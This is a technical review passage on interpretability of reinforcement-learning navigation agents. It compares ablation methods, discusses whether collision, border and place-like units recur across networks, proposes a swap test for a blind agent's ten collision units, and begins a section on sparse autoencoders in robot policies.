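Experimenters commonly change a unit by setting it to zero, fixing it at its average, or giving it the value it had at another moment. For example, a hypothetical contact unit might have a value of 0.9 after collisions and 0.5 after all other steps. If one step in ten ends in a collision, its average is 0.54.

| Method | Value after a collision | Value after any other step |
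|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Zeroing | 0 | 0 |
| Fixing at the average | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Swapping between the two kinds of step | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Zeroing the unit gives the network a value that never occurred in training, so if the agent then navigates badly, the cause may be the unusual value rather than the lost information. Fixing the unit at its average disturbs the network less here, because it shifts the value by only 0.04 on nine steps in ten and amounts to a nearly permanent "no collision" signal. A swap uses only values that the unit actually takes. It can also create a false collision signal, which the other two methods can't, so it allows a much more specific prediction about behaviour.

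In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that fixing units in image classifiers at their average values did significantly more damage than fixing them at zero. Those units can't go below zero, so zero means "off", a value the rest of the network probably receives often. Hidden-state values in a GRU or LSTM run from −1 to 1, and zero doesn't mean "off" there.

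In an agent with memory, how long the change lasts also matters. If a unit stays fixed for a whole episode, the other units update from the wrong value at every step, and each altered action takes the agent somewhere it would not otherwise have gone. A lower final score reflects both effects. Changing the unit at one step and watching the next few actions gives a result that is much easier to interpret.

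### Removing units from iSEE's agents

Dwivedi and colleagues removed units by fixing each one at its average activation over the training episodes, then measured SPL, success rate and episode length. They chose the units by their Shapley values and removed randomly chosen units for comparison.

In the ObjectGoal agent with ResNet18, removing ten of the units that best predicted whether the target was visible cut SPL sharply. When the researchers removed more of them, the success rate began to fall too. Removing 50 random units had no significant effect on any of the three measures.

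Removing the free-space units, which include unit 402, lowered SPL less than removing the target units did, but it raised the success rate. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the agent may have explored more.

A failed episode contributes nothing to SPL, so an episode that newly succeeds can only raise it. The fall in SPL must therefore come from episodes that the intact agent completed, in which the altered agent took longer routes or failed. Extra pushes against obstacles can't explain the fall directly, because a blocked move adds nothing to the path length in SPL. But one would expect extra pushes from an agent that had lost its obstacle detector. A count of failed moves would have tested for them, but the researchers' three measures do not.

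In the PointGoal agent with the small image network, removing up to 50 free-space units or up to 50 random units changed almost nothing. Removing the 50 units that best predicted the distance from the starting point reduced SPL and success almost to zero, and episodes ran to the 500-step limit.

Dwivedi and colleagues found that six of those 50 units, chosen for predicting how far the agent had come, were also among the top 50 for predicting the distance to the target. Removing only those six also caused a drastic drop in performance. Some of the other units, such as unit 311, hardly vary, so fixing them at their average has almost no effect. The damage therefore came largely from losing the target's distance, and the label the researchers had used to choose the units was misleading about why they mattered.

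Two random sets of 50 units out of 512 would share about five, so an overlap of six is unsurprising. Which units the sets share matters more, and here they included unit 406, the best single predictor of the target's distance. Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that about five units represent the target in the PointGoal agent. A random set of 50 would miss all five about 60% of the time. Removing a single random set can therefore look harmless by luck, so a reliable control needs many random draws.

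The researchers also removed units that were not relevant to any concept the agent had learned:

| Share of these units removed | ObjectGoal SPL | ObjectGoal success | PointGoal SPL | PointGoal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 45.5% | 71.4 | 87.9% |
| 25% | 22.5 | 44.5% | 65.9 | 86.5% |
| 50% | 20.4 | 41.9% | 31.4 | 57.8% |

The PointGoal agent lost more than half its SPL when half of these units were removed. Dwivedi and colleagues take this to mean that the units encode something useful that they hadn't thought to test. That may be right, but fixing so many units at once could also put the memory into states the network has never encountered, which would hurt performance whatever the units encode. If the units do encode an untested concept, it may be contact. The trees could not predict collisions from the PointGoal agent's memory, so no unit would have been listed as a collision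 unit, even if many of them each held a little information about contact.

### Redundancy

Dwivedi and colleagues explain the harmless removals by redundancy, meaning that several units carry the same information. For example, suppose three units each have the value 1 when the way ahead is blocked and 0 otherwise, and the agent turns whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. If one unit is fixed at 0, the sum at an obstacle is still 2, and if two are fixed at 0, it is 1, so the agent turns in both cases. It walks into obstacles only when all three are fixed at 0. Someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, even though together they control whether the agent turns.

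The PointGoal result is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with a simpler one, that the agent never used the free-space information. Untrained networks with the same position sensor also carried that information, which suggests that some of it does not depend on training. Refitting the free-space probe on the 462 units left after the removal could help distinguish the two explanations. If the new probe did badly and the agent still navigated well, it would be very unlikely that the agent needed the information the probe was meant to detect. If the probe still did well, redundancy would remain possible, and the experimenter would have to keep removing units until the information was gone.

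### Selectivity and importance can come apart

People tend to assume that a unit which responds to one thing only must be important for that thing. Morcos and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in 2018. For each unit in three image classifiers they calculated

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for its favourite class of image and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.8 for cats and 0.2 for everything else scores 0.6. (The formula needs activities that are never negative, so it can't be applied unchanged to an LSTM's memory.) They then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the classifier became.

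A unit's selectivity predicted very little about how much damage removing it would cause. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, where 1 would mean that more selective units always mattered more. In a larger network trained on photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Pooling the layers may partly explain the negative correlation, because early layers were less selective and more damaging to remove. But the later layers, considered separately, showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might be a misleading way to understand a network.

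Within months, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied by showing that removing one unit often greatly reduces accuracy on a few classes, and that the unit's selectivity predicts this class-specific loss reasonably well. Such losses barely change overall accuracy. If a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes and its accuracy on one of them falls by 50 percentage points, its overall accuracy falls by 0.05 points.

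Any test of a collision neuron that relies on SPL could dilute the effect in the same way, since most of an episode may have little to do with the moment after a bump. The test has to measure what the agent does just after contact.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises the problem of redundancy again. When researchers removed units cumulatively instead of one at a time, selectivity looked mildly beneficial after all. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that removing a unit can show whether a trained network depends on it, but not whether the network had to learn a selective unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by penalising selectivity during training, and found that networks could do without it and in some cases did better. The equivalent for the blind agent would be to penalise any single unit that separates blocked moves from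 free ones. If the agent still navigated as well, dedicated collision neurons would be one way to solve the task, but not a necessary one.

These were all image classifiers. A recent case comes from agents that play the video game Pong. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, froze the image-processing layers at their random starting weights and trained only the layers above them. In one agent, just three of the 64 neurons in the first trained layer were active, which made it possible to examine each of them:

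| Neuron | How well it separates the actions (Fisher ratio) | Correlation with the value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 |

The Fisher ratio compares how much a neuron's average activation differs between actions with how much its activation varies within each action. By this measure, neuron 54 barely distinguishes the actions, so a search for action neurons would discard it. But when Norton removed it, the agent's average score fell from +19.4 to +7.4, on a scale from −21 to +21.

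Norton explains this by calling neuron 54 a value encoder. The agent computes its actions and its estimate of future reward from the same layers, and the neuron tracks the estimate. This can't be the whole explanation, because the value estimate guides training but doesn't choose actions during play. The 12-point loss must therefore come from the shared layers' effect on the actions. Neuron 42 also correlates with the value estimate, almost exactly as strongly as neuron 54 does.

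Neuron 54 may work in combination with the other two. For instance, it might determine whether a high value of neuron 42 means "up" or "stay". The Fisher ratio would miss this because it is computed for one neuron at a time. Alternatively, neuron 54 may have a large and fairly steady value, in which case setting it to zero removes a constant that the next layer's computation depends on. Fixing the neuron at its average would keep that constant and remove only the information in its variation.

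Norton's agents for another game, Freeway, show the opposite mismatch. A player who always presses "up" in Freeway gets about 65% of the best possible score without looking at the screen. One agent had four active neurons in the same layer, and removing them all changed its score only from 22.0 to 21.9. Another had five, and removing them cut its score from 20.8 to 0, a difference that could not have been predicted from the activity counts.

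The units that make the blind agent change direction after it registers a collision could also lie outside the ten, because a collision probe would not specifically select for them.

### Edits to obstacles and goals in other agents

The most convincing evidence that an agent uses an obstacle signal comes from *Understanding RL vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). The paper studies an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past saws and enemies to reach a coin. The agent's network sees one image at a time and has no memory.

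Its image layers consist of channels. A channel is one detector that the network applies at every position in the image, so it contains a whole grid of units. Hilton and colleagues looked for directions, meaning weighted combinations of channels, that accounted for the agent's value estimate. One direction responded to saws and another to enemies moving left. To blind the agent to a direction $v$, they altered the next layer's weights so that it received the activity only after multiplication by

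$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

which subtracts whatever part of the activity lies along $v$. If $v$ is $(0, 1, 0)$, activity of $(3, 5, 2)$ becomes $(3, 0, 2)$. The directions they had found lay close to single channels, so in practice each edit came near to deleting one channel.

They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had hit when it failed:

| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
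|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Removing the saw direction made the agent run into saws but didn't affect its other abilities. The second edit also affected how the agent dealt with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can turn round. Hilton and colleagues could show these effects because they counted the specific mistake each edit should cause, which iSEE's measures didn't do.

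When the saws were made invisible to measure the effect of complete blindness to them, the original agent failed because of saws in 32.20% of levels. The edit therefore produced about 39% of the full effect. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50% at best without harming other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws.

The saw detector signals an obstacle ahead and carries little information about contact. Touching a saw ends the attempt, so a record of the contact would be useless even if the network had memory to store it.

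Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, worked at all three levels, but on a goal signal rather than a collision signal. Their network, which another team had trained, takes a picture of a maze as input and moves a mouse towards some cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner, and in other mazes the mouse sometimes heads for that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, and the researchers identified 11 that track the position of the cheese.

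In their best-known intervention, the researchers set a single unit in channel 55 to +5.5, leaving the layer's other 32,767 values unchanged. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze, though this didn't work for every location. They had also tuned the 5.5 by hand on one maze, so the experiment shows what the network can respond to more clearly than how it normally behaves.

The whole-channel experiment is closer to normal operation because it used natural values. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity of all 11 channels with activity from a different maze. At a fork between the cheese and the corner, the network's preferred action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% is a baseline for interpreting the 40%, since it estimates the effect of the replacement itself or of other information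 the channels carry.

They added a control with 11 random channels, this time averaging the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Donor maze with cheese in the same place | Donor maze with cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

A different cheese position made the change larger only in the cheese-tracking channels. The difference is small, probably in part because the best move on many squares doesn't depend on where the cheese is. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than any edit to the 11 channels did, so this network too contains other copies of the signal.

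Finally, they intervened on directions in the layer's activity. They recorded the activity with and without the cheese and called the difference a cheese vector. Subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Because erasing a signal and strengthening it can lead to quite different conclusions about the same part of a network, a good test includes both.

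Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, intervened on an agent that, unlike the CoinRun agent and the maze network, has a memory. It is a GRU with 128 units that navigates 10 × 10 mazes while seeing only the squares next to it. The agent tries each maze repeatedly and keeps its memory between attempts, so its routes get shorter.

They acted on directions, which they found with canonical correlation analysis. Given two sets of measurements, this method looks for a weighted sum of each such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. One set was the GRU's memory and the other was a picture of the agent's path. They then inserted memory values that belonged to the best route:

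| Intervention | Typical steps until the agent settled on a route |
|---|---|
| None | about 250 |
| Insert the memory for the best route | about 50 |
| Insert it, but randomise everything outside the path-related directions | about 50 |
| Insert it, but randomise the path-related directions | about 250 |

The inserted directions evidently carry enough information to speed the agent up. It is less clear whether the agent needs them. Li and Liu write that disturbing them doubles path length and halves success, but in these results, randomising them only returned the agent to the 250 steps it normally takes without the insertion. The experiment also doesn't isolate information about walls or collisions, because a memory of the best route contains much else.

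### A swap test for the ten units

Wijmans and colleagues describe interventions on the blind agent's memory as a whole, which limit its length or transplant it into another agent, so they can't show whether the ten collision units affect anything. Swapping those units' activations between a collision and a free forward step would test this.

The simulator makes the hard part, matching the two moments, fairly easy. The experimenter saves the simulation's state just before an unobstructed forward move, lets the agent make the move, then restores the saved state, adds a temporary obstacle, and has the agent try the same move again. The two resulting memories share the same episode history and last action, and differ only because one move succeeded and the other did not.

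Call the memory after the free move $s^F$ and the memory after the collision $s^C$. The experimenter builds a hybrid, $s^{F \leftarrow C}$, which takes the ten units from $s^C$ and the other 3,062 from $s^F$. The position stored elsewhere in the hybrid shows a free step, while the ten units show a collision. If $\pi(\text{turn} \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent turns, the share of the normal collision response that the ten units produce is

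$$E = \frac{\pi(\text{turn} \mid s^{F \leftarrow C}) - \pi(\text{turn} \mid s^F)}{\pi(\text{turn} \mid s^C) - \pi(\text{turn} \mid s^F)}$$

If the agent turns with probability 0.2 after a free step and 0.8 after a collision, and the swap raises the first probability to 0.65, then $E$ is 0.75. The reverse hybrid puts the ten units' values from the free step into the memory of a collision, to test whether the agent keeps pushing against a wall it has just hit.

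Judging by the next action alone may not be enough, because a swapped unit outside the top layer's hidden state can't have an effect until the following step. A swapped hidden-state value lasts only one step, while a swapped cell-state value can persist. The experimenter should therefore follow the agent for perhaps ten steps and repeat the test with both the cell state and the hidden state of every cell involved.

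Two controls are needed. The first swaps many random sets of ten units, chosen so that their values differ between the two memories about as much as those of the collision units do. Without this matching, the random swaps would look harmless simply because they change the memory less. The second swaps ten units selected to predict the last action. The last action was forward in both cases, so these units should have nearly the same values in both memories, and swapping them should do very little.

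| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The ten units change behaviour in both directions and the controls don't | The policy uses the contact signal in these units |
| A false collision makes the agent turn, but erasing a real one doesn't stop it turning | Other units carry contact too, and either source is enough |
| Erasing a real collision makes the agent push on, but a false one has no effect | The policy needs these units together with other evidence, such as the stored position |
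| Random units change behaviour as much as the ten do | The swap disrupts the memory in general |
| Last-action units change behaviour | The moments differ in more than contact, or these units carry contact as well |
| The ten units have no effect, though the agent normally acts differently after a collision | The policy gets its information about contact from elsewhere in the memory |
| The agent acts the same after a collision as after a free step | There is no collision response to explain at these places |

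The last result would make $E$ meaningless, because its denominator would be close to zero, so the experimenter should check for it first.

Feng and colleagues later used the same logic, in November 2026, when they swapped memories between trials of their legged robot. But they swapped the robot's entire contact memory, which it had learned with a teacher's help, whereas the blind agent's ten units are a small selection from a memory that nobody trained to record collisions.

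If the ten units passed as a group, the experimenter would next swap them one at a time. A single unit with an $E$ close to that of all ten could reasonably be called a collision neuron. If every unit had almost no effect alone, the units could be carrying copies of one signal or parts of a shared code, and the experimenter would have to swap pairs and larger sets to tell which.

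## Do wall and obstacle units recur in other networks?

Wijmans and colleagues found their ten units in LSTM agents of one design, trained on one task. If collision neurons are a natural solution to moving among walls, similar units should appear when the architecture, the task or the random seed changes. Researchers have found units that respond near walls in several other kinds of network. None reports a unit that responds to contact, but in most of their experiments the agent either never continued after touching a wall or had no memory with which to detect the contact.

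### Border units in networks that track position

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a network of 100 recurrent units to track a simulated animal's position in an empty arena. At each step, the network receives the animal's speed and direction and outputs the animal's x and y coordinates. To detect a collision, the blind agent has to do the reverse and infer a movement from two positions.

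Each unit's activity $u_i$ lies between −1 and 1, and each output is a weighted sum, $y_j = \sum_i W_{ji}u_i$. Training reduced the squared error of the outputs and penalized large weights and high activity. Cueva and Wei then mapped every unit's average activity at each place in the arena. Some units peaked at regularly spaced spots, like the grid cells in a rat's entorhinal cortex, a brain area involved in navigation. Many others were most active along the boundary, usually along one wall, like the border cells in the same brain area.

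Early in training all the units had border-like maps, and some later became grid-like. Cueva and Wei suggest that border responses may be easier to wire up. One possible reason is that, to output x as a weighted sum, the network needs units whose activity rises or falls from west to east. A unit whose activity rises in that direction is most active at the east wall.

These units can't be contact detectors, because the animal never hits anything. Whenever its next direction would take it out of the arena, the program draws new directions until one keeps it inside, so the network receives no touch signal and no move is ever blocked. Cueva and Wei conclude that border cells may form without tactile cues, perhaps because the animal's movements near a boundary are lopsided.

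Border units are also poor candidates for an obstacle-ahead signal. Such a signal has to switch off when the animal faces away from the wall, but the two border units whose tuning the paper illustrates respond near a wall and depend only weakly on the direction the animal faces.

A unit of this kind could easily pass for a collision neuron in an agent that does bump into things. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, 2,000 of them in a strip along the walls, and 100 of those end in a collision. An imagined unit that is active throughout the strip is active after all 100 collisions and after 1,900 of the other 9,900 steps, or 19%. Its AUC for collisions is

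$$\frac{8{,}000}{9{,}900} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1{,}900}{9{,}900} \approx 0.90$$

although only one in twenty of its activations follows a collision. Within the strip it is always on, so its AUC there is only 0.5.

Cueva and Wei's network was also trained in a single arena, with walls that never moved. The blind agent's coordinates reset every episode, so a unit tied to fixed coordinates would be useless to it. To have a border unit, the agent would have to learn where the walls are during the episode, and it would need to bump into them first.

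### What navigation agents develop

Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025), in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, studied networks that have to decide where to go, rather than only report a position. People and artificial agents had to find a goal on an 8 × 8 grid, with a new layout every time. Each square held an object. On each step, the player could choose either a direction or a neighbouring object to move to. The researchers trained 20 agents from different random seeds, each using an LSTM with 100 units.

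The numbering of units in an LSTM is arbitrary, because swapping two cells together with all their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The same type of unit can therefore recur across seeds under different numbers. To test for recurrence, researchers can compare how many units of each type a network contains, or how well its best unit performs.

To classify the units, Lan and colleagues ran each agent in four layouts, each with two landmarks, and averaged every unit's cell state at each of the 64 squares. That gave 256 values per unit. An analysis of variance then tested whether those values depended on the quarter of the grid the agent was in, on whether it was at or next to a landmark, or on both:

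| Type of unit | What its activity depends on | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | quarter of the grid only | 22.9% |
| Landmark | nearness to a landmark only | 6.4% |
| Conjunctive | both | 65.8% |

The spatial units were often most active near the edges of the grid, which the researchers compare to boundary cells in the brain. But the test can't distinguish a unit that prefers a stretch of edge from one that prefers a whole quarter of the grid, where seven of the 16 squares are on the outer edge. The shares also depend on statistical significance rather than effect size. The researchers had smoothed the values across neighbouring squares, so the 256 values were not independent, and slight preferences could count as significant. The large conjunctive group may therefore include many units with only slight preferences.

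The study provides no evidence about contact detection, because the program removed every move into a wall or obstacle from the agent's options. The agent's inputs included its displacement on the previous step, which a contact detector would use, but this was never zero after an attempted move. The network also didn't need to work out whether there were obstacles ahead, because it received a special code for any neighbouring square that was blocked.

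Lan and colleagues tested whether particular units mattered by setting groups of them to zero. In each agent, they picked the ten units whose activity best explained its preferences among directions, ten that best explained its preferences among objects, and ten that explained neither. Zeroing the direction units did the most harm when only directions were available, and zeroing the object units did the most harm when only objects were. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce this pattern. However, the result is less surprising than it would be for units chosen by what they encode, because the researchers chose these units for their link to the agent's actions. The same method could be applied to the blind agent by finding the units that best explain turning after a forward move, then checking whether they overlap with the ten collision units.

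The available actions can also change which units develop. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022), in *Navigation task and action space*, trained agents in a square room with coloured walls on two tasks. In one, the goal was an unmarked spot that stayed in the same place. In the other, a red cylinder marked the goal and moved every ten trials. Some agents could move only in absolute directions, such as north, while others could move only relative to their own heading, by going forward or turning. The researchers examined the 50 units just before the output:

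| Task | Absolute moves | Relative moves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, unmarked goal | place-like units | no place-like units |
| Visible cue that moves | few place-like units and few vector units | mostly vector units |

A place-like unit is active in one region of the room whichever way the agent faces. A vector unit is active when the cue is at a certain distance and angle from the agent. Neither the task nor the set of actions alone determined which unit types appeared. The agents learned both tasks with either set of actions, so none of these unit types is necessary for reaching the goal in familiar conditions. But when the agents started from new places or looked for the cue in new places, those with the better-matched set of actions did better.

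The blind agent moves relative to its heading, so "forward" is the only action that can end in a collision, and a single unit could mark every failed forward move. An agent that chose among north, south, east and west could be blocked after any of these actions, and it might develop one contact unit for all four or a separate unit for each. Nobody has tried this variation on the original experiment, but it would take few resources.

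Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's agents could walk into walls. An agent that did so stayed where it was and lost one point, the same penalty as for an ordinary step. But the network has no memory and does not receive its last action as input. The picture is the same before and after a blocked move, so nothing in the network can distinguish the two. Without memory, the network also can't contain looming-sensitive neurons, which respond to the growing image of an approaching object. It could have an obstacle-ahead unit, but the classification had no category for walls. A unit active along one wall would probably count as place-like, since the rule requires only a field that covers less than half the room and stays in the same place when the agent turns.

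Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, found less clear-cut activity in single units. Their agents have a GRU with 64 units and see the colour and distance of the nearest wall along each of 12 lines of sight. In maps of average activity, some units clearly favoured corners, a corridor or the area near its entrance, while others were too noisy to interpret. The maps became smoother early in training, as the agents learned the basic route. Liu and Borisyuk recommend studying groups of units together, because patterns that are hard to see in one unit can be clear in a group. Their maps average over all the time an agent spent at a place, so they would blend a unit's response to hitting a wall with its response to walking past it.

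### Comparing architectures

The studies discussed so far each used one type of network. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained six types on the same tasks and measured how cleanly single neurons match single behaviours (*Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*).

They had no list of behaviours to start from, so they derived one. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from the state of the simulated robot. Every route through the tree is a series of conditions, such as "the back thigh is raised and the front shin is moving forward", and each route counts as one behaviour. The researchers then calculated how much each neuron's activity reveals about each behaviour. Leaving out a correction for behaviours that overlap, their main score for a behaviour $k$ is

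$$\text{gap}_k = \frac{I(z_1;k) - I(z_2;k)}{H(k)}$$

where $H(k)$ is the uncertainty about whether the behaviour is occurring, $z_1$ is the neuron that removes most of it, and $z_2$ the runner-up. If the uncertainty is 1 bit and the two neurons remove 0.6 and 0.1 bits, the gap is 0.5. The final score averages the gap over all behaviours.

| Network | Running (HalfCheetah) | Driving from camera images |
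|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.182 | 0.135 |
| GRU | 0.183 | 0.161 |
| LSTM | 0.145 | 0.195 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.188 | 0.159 |
| CfC | 0.160 | 0.139 |
| NCP | 0.216 | 0.390 |

The ODE-RNN and CfC are recurrent networks that work in continuous time. The NCP, or neural circuit policy, is a related design with wiring inspired by a worm's nervous system. It scored highest on both tasks, but part of its lead may come from the choice of neurons, because the researchers examined only one layer of the NCP, the "command neurons", but the whole recurrent state of the other recurrent networks. The LSTM had the lowest score for running and the second highest for driving, so these results don't show that LSTMs are especially likely, or unlikely, to have single-purpose neurons.

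Duplicate neurons also lower the gap. If two neurons mark a behaviour equally well, the gap for that behaviour is 0 before the correction, even if both are perfect detectors. The blind agent's memory represents each LSTM cell twice, so a perfect collision cell with an open output gate could get a gap close to 0.

One neuron comes close to a contact signal. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, neuron 3 of an NCP was most active when the runner was at risk of losing its balance, for example because a foot came down too early. The tree links the neuron to stumbling forward and to flipping over. An early touchdown is an unexpected contact, but the neuron's activity during a flip suggests that it tracks instability more generally. Wang and colleagues' trees use only the variables the researchers supply, from one moment at a time. A rule such as "the last action was forward and the position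 did not change" spans two moments, so this method could not give a neuron that label even if the rule described the neuron perfectly.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, look for groups of neurons, on the grounds that single ones seldom mean much by themselves. They also change the training so that groups form. Each neuron gets a position on an imaginary sheet, and each connection adds a cost to the training objective:

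$$\log\big((d_{ij}-d_s)\,|w_{ij}|+1\big)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection, $d_{ij}$ is its length, and $d_s$ is a constant that sets how much length affects the penalty. Long connections are penalized more than short ones, so training reduces the penalty by linking nearby neurons and removing most other connections. An algorithm then looks for groups with strong connections inside and weak ones outside, and merges groups partly according to whether their neurons are active together.

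In Soligo and colleagues' moving-obstacle task, the agent has to reach a goal on a 4 × 4 grid while avoiding three obstacles. A three-dimensional version uses a smaller grid with two levels. The modules that formed each correspond to an axis of movement, not to the goal or the obstacles. When the researchers disabled one module in the three-dimensional task by setting all its parameters to −50, forward and backward moves fell by 83%. The agent succeeded less often, but the share of its actions that ended in failure did not rise. Information about obstacles was evidently not concentrated in the disabled module, or the remaining moves would have ended in failure more often.

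The strongest penalties made these networks rely more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles'. When modules first appeared, average success had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks but by only 0.8% in a task without moving obstacles. Perhaps avoiding obstacles takes more connections than heading for a goal, so it gets worse first when connections are penalized. But the two kinds of task differ in other ways, and the researchers don't test this explanation.

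A collision ends the episode in this task, so a record of it would be useless, and the network has no memory to keep one in. The same gap runs through most of the studies above:

| Study | When the agent meets a wall or obstacle | Memory of earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cueva and Wei | the program redraws its direction before contact | yes |
| Lan and colleagues | the program rules out the move | yes |
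| Vijayabaskaran and Cheng | it stays put and can try again | no |
| Soligo and colleagues | the episode ends | no |

An agent can develop a contact unit like the blind agent's only if it survives collisions and remembers the previous step. None of these four experiments meets both conditions, so the absence of contact units from their results is not evidence against the blind-agent finding.

### Spatial units in untrained networks

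A more serious challenge is that units with a spatial label may appear even in networks that have learned nothing about space. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) showed views of a virtual room to networks designed to recognise objects in photographs. Many units met the criteria for place cells, head-direction cells or border cells, although the networks had never navigated. Networks with random weights contained such units too. When the researchers excluded the units that looked most spatial, a decoder could still recover spatial information from the rest. They conclude that these cell types are inevitable in a complex network and unnecessary for representing space.

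A random network could produce a border unit. Blue fills the picture when the agent is close to a blue wall, so any unit that happens to give blue a positive weight will be more active there than in the middle of the room, and a map of its activity will show a band along that wall. The mechanism is even simpler in the blind agent, which receives its coordinates as inputs. A random unit with a positive weight on the x coordinate will be most active at one end of whatever building the agent is in.

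The usual objection is that decoding shows where information is available, not what a system uses. Luo and colleagues' networks don't act, so removing a unit can't impair their navigation. Networks that act sometimes do depend on units of a particular type. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng added noise to one unit at a time and then to whole groups. In agents that sought a fixed goal with absolute moves, noise in place-like units did the most damage. This only partly answers the objection, because in agents that followed the visible cue, noise in any single unit was disastrous, so a unit's type didn't indicate how much it mattered.

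Another reply is that a picture alone can't account for everything spatial cells do. Some place cells in rats keep firing in the right spots after the lights go out, which a network that processes each picture separately could not reproduce. Detecting contact also requires comparing two moments, so a random image network can't have a contact unit. A random LSTM might, since iSEE's untrained networks already held some information about whether the agent had just moved. Luo and colleagues' results therefore strengthen the case for testing the blind agent's ten units against the best ten in an untrained LSTM.

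Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) raise a different doubt in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. Several teams had reported that grid cells emerge when a network learns to track its position, which suggested that grid cells are the natural solution to the task. Schaeffer and colleagues trained thousands of such networks with different architectures and settings. Most learned to track position, but grid cells appeared only with particular design choices, above all the choice of how to encode the position that the network had to report. They tended to emerge when the targets were artificial place cells with a carefully chosen shape and width, but did not emerge when the targets were plain coordinates.

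Cueva and Wei used plain coordinates and reported grid-like units. However, the units' patterns changed with the arena and were rectangular in a square one, whereas a rat's grid cells usually form triangular patterns even in a square box. Lan and colleagues, whose agents relied heavily on directions and distances, found no strong evidence of grid cells.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators*. They argue that a mathematical theory had already specified the conditions under which grid cells should form, and that Schaeffer and colleagues' networks produced them when those conditions held and not otherwise. Both sides agree that design choices decide the outcome, but they disagree about whether choices whose effects a theory can predict should count as arbitrary.

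Later models remove some of the choices that drew the criticism. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), the network has no spatial targets and learns only to predict its next sensory observation. Both grid cells and place cells develop, although place cells dominate in some settings. Place-like units on their own seem less sensitive to the setup. *Time Makes Space* (2024) trained a network on continuous streams of sensory experience and found place-like units across a range of settings. In a typical run, about 10% of the network's units were active, and about 80% of those carried far more information about location than the inputs did. *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (2016) found units with stable preferred places on several localisation tasks, from a single familiar environment to a more general version. Those units hardly responded to heading,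 although they all received it as an input.

The complaint about settings applies fully to the blind agent, but the complaint about targets applies only weakly because neither the agent's reward nor its outputs include collisions. A signal found in one training run might depend on the size of the memory, the penalty for delay or the use of the last action as an input. Retraining the agent with several seeds and a few altered settings, then repeating the ten-unit selection each time, would show how well the 96% accuracy replicates. Repeating the 2 billion steps of training would take a lot of compute, but a smaller agent in simpler buildings would be a reasonable start.

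### Sparse autoencoders in robot policies

The newest robot policies have too many units to inspect one at a time, and these units seldom have a clear meaning. Many are vision-language-action models, which use transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. OpenVLA, for example, has seven billion parameters, and each of its layers represents every image patch and every word with 4,096 numbers. Researchers in 2026 have mostly analysed such policies with sparse autoencoders.

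Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, describe the method in detail. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activity vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction of length 1, called a feature. The number $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the feature is active, and it can't be negative. Training minimises

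$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i$$

so the sum has to be close to the original vector while using as little total activation as possible.

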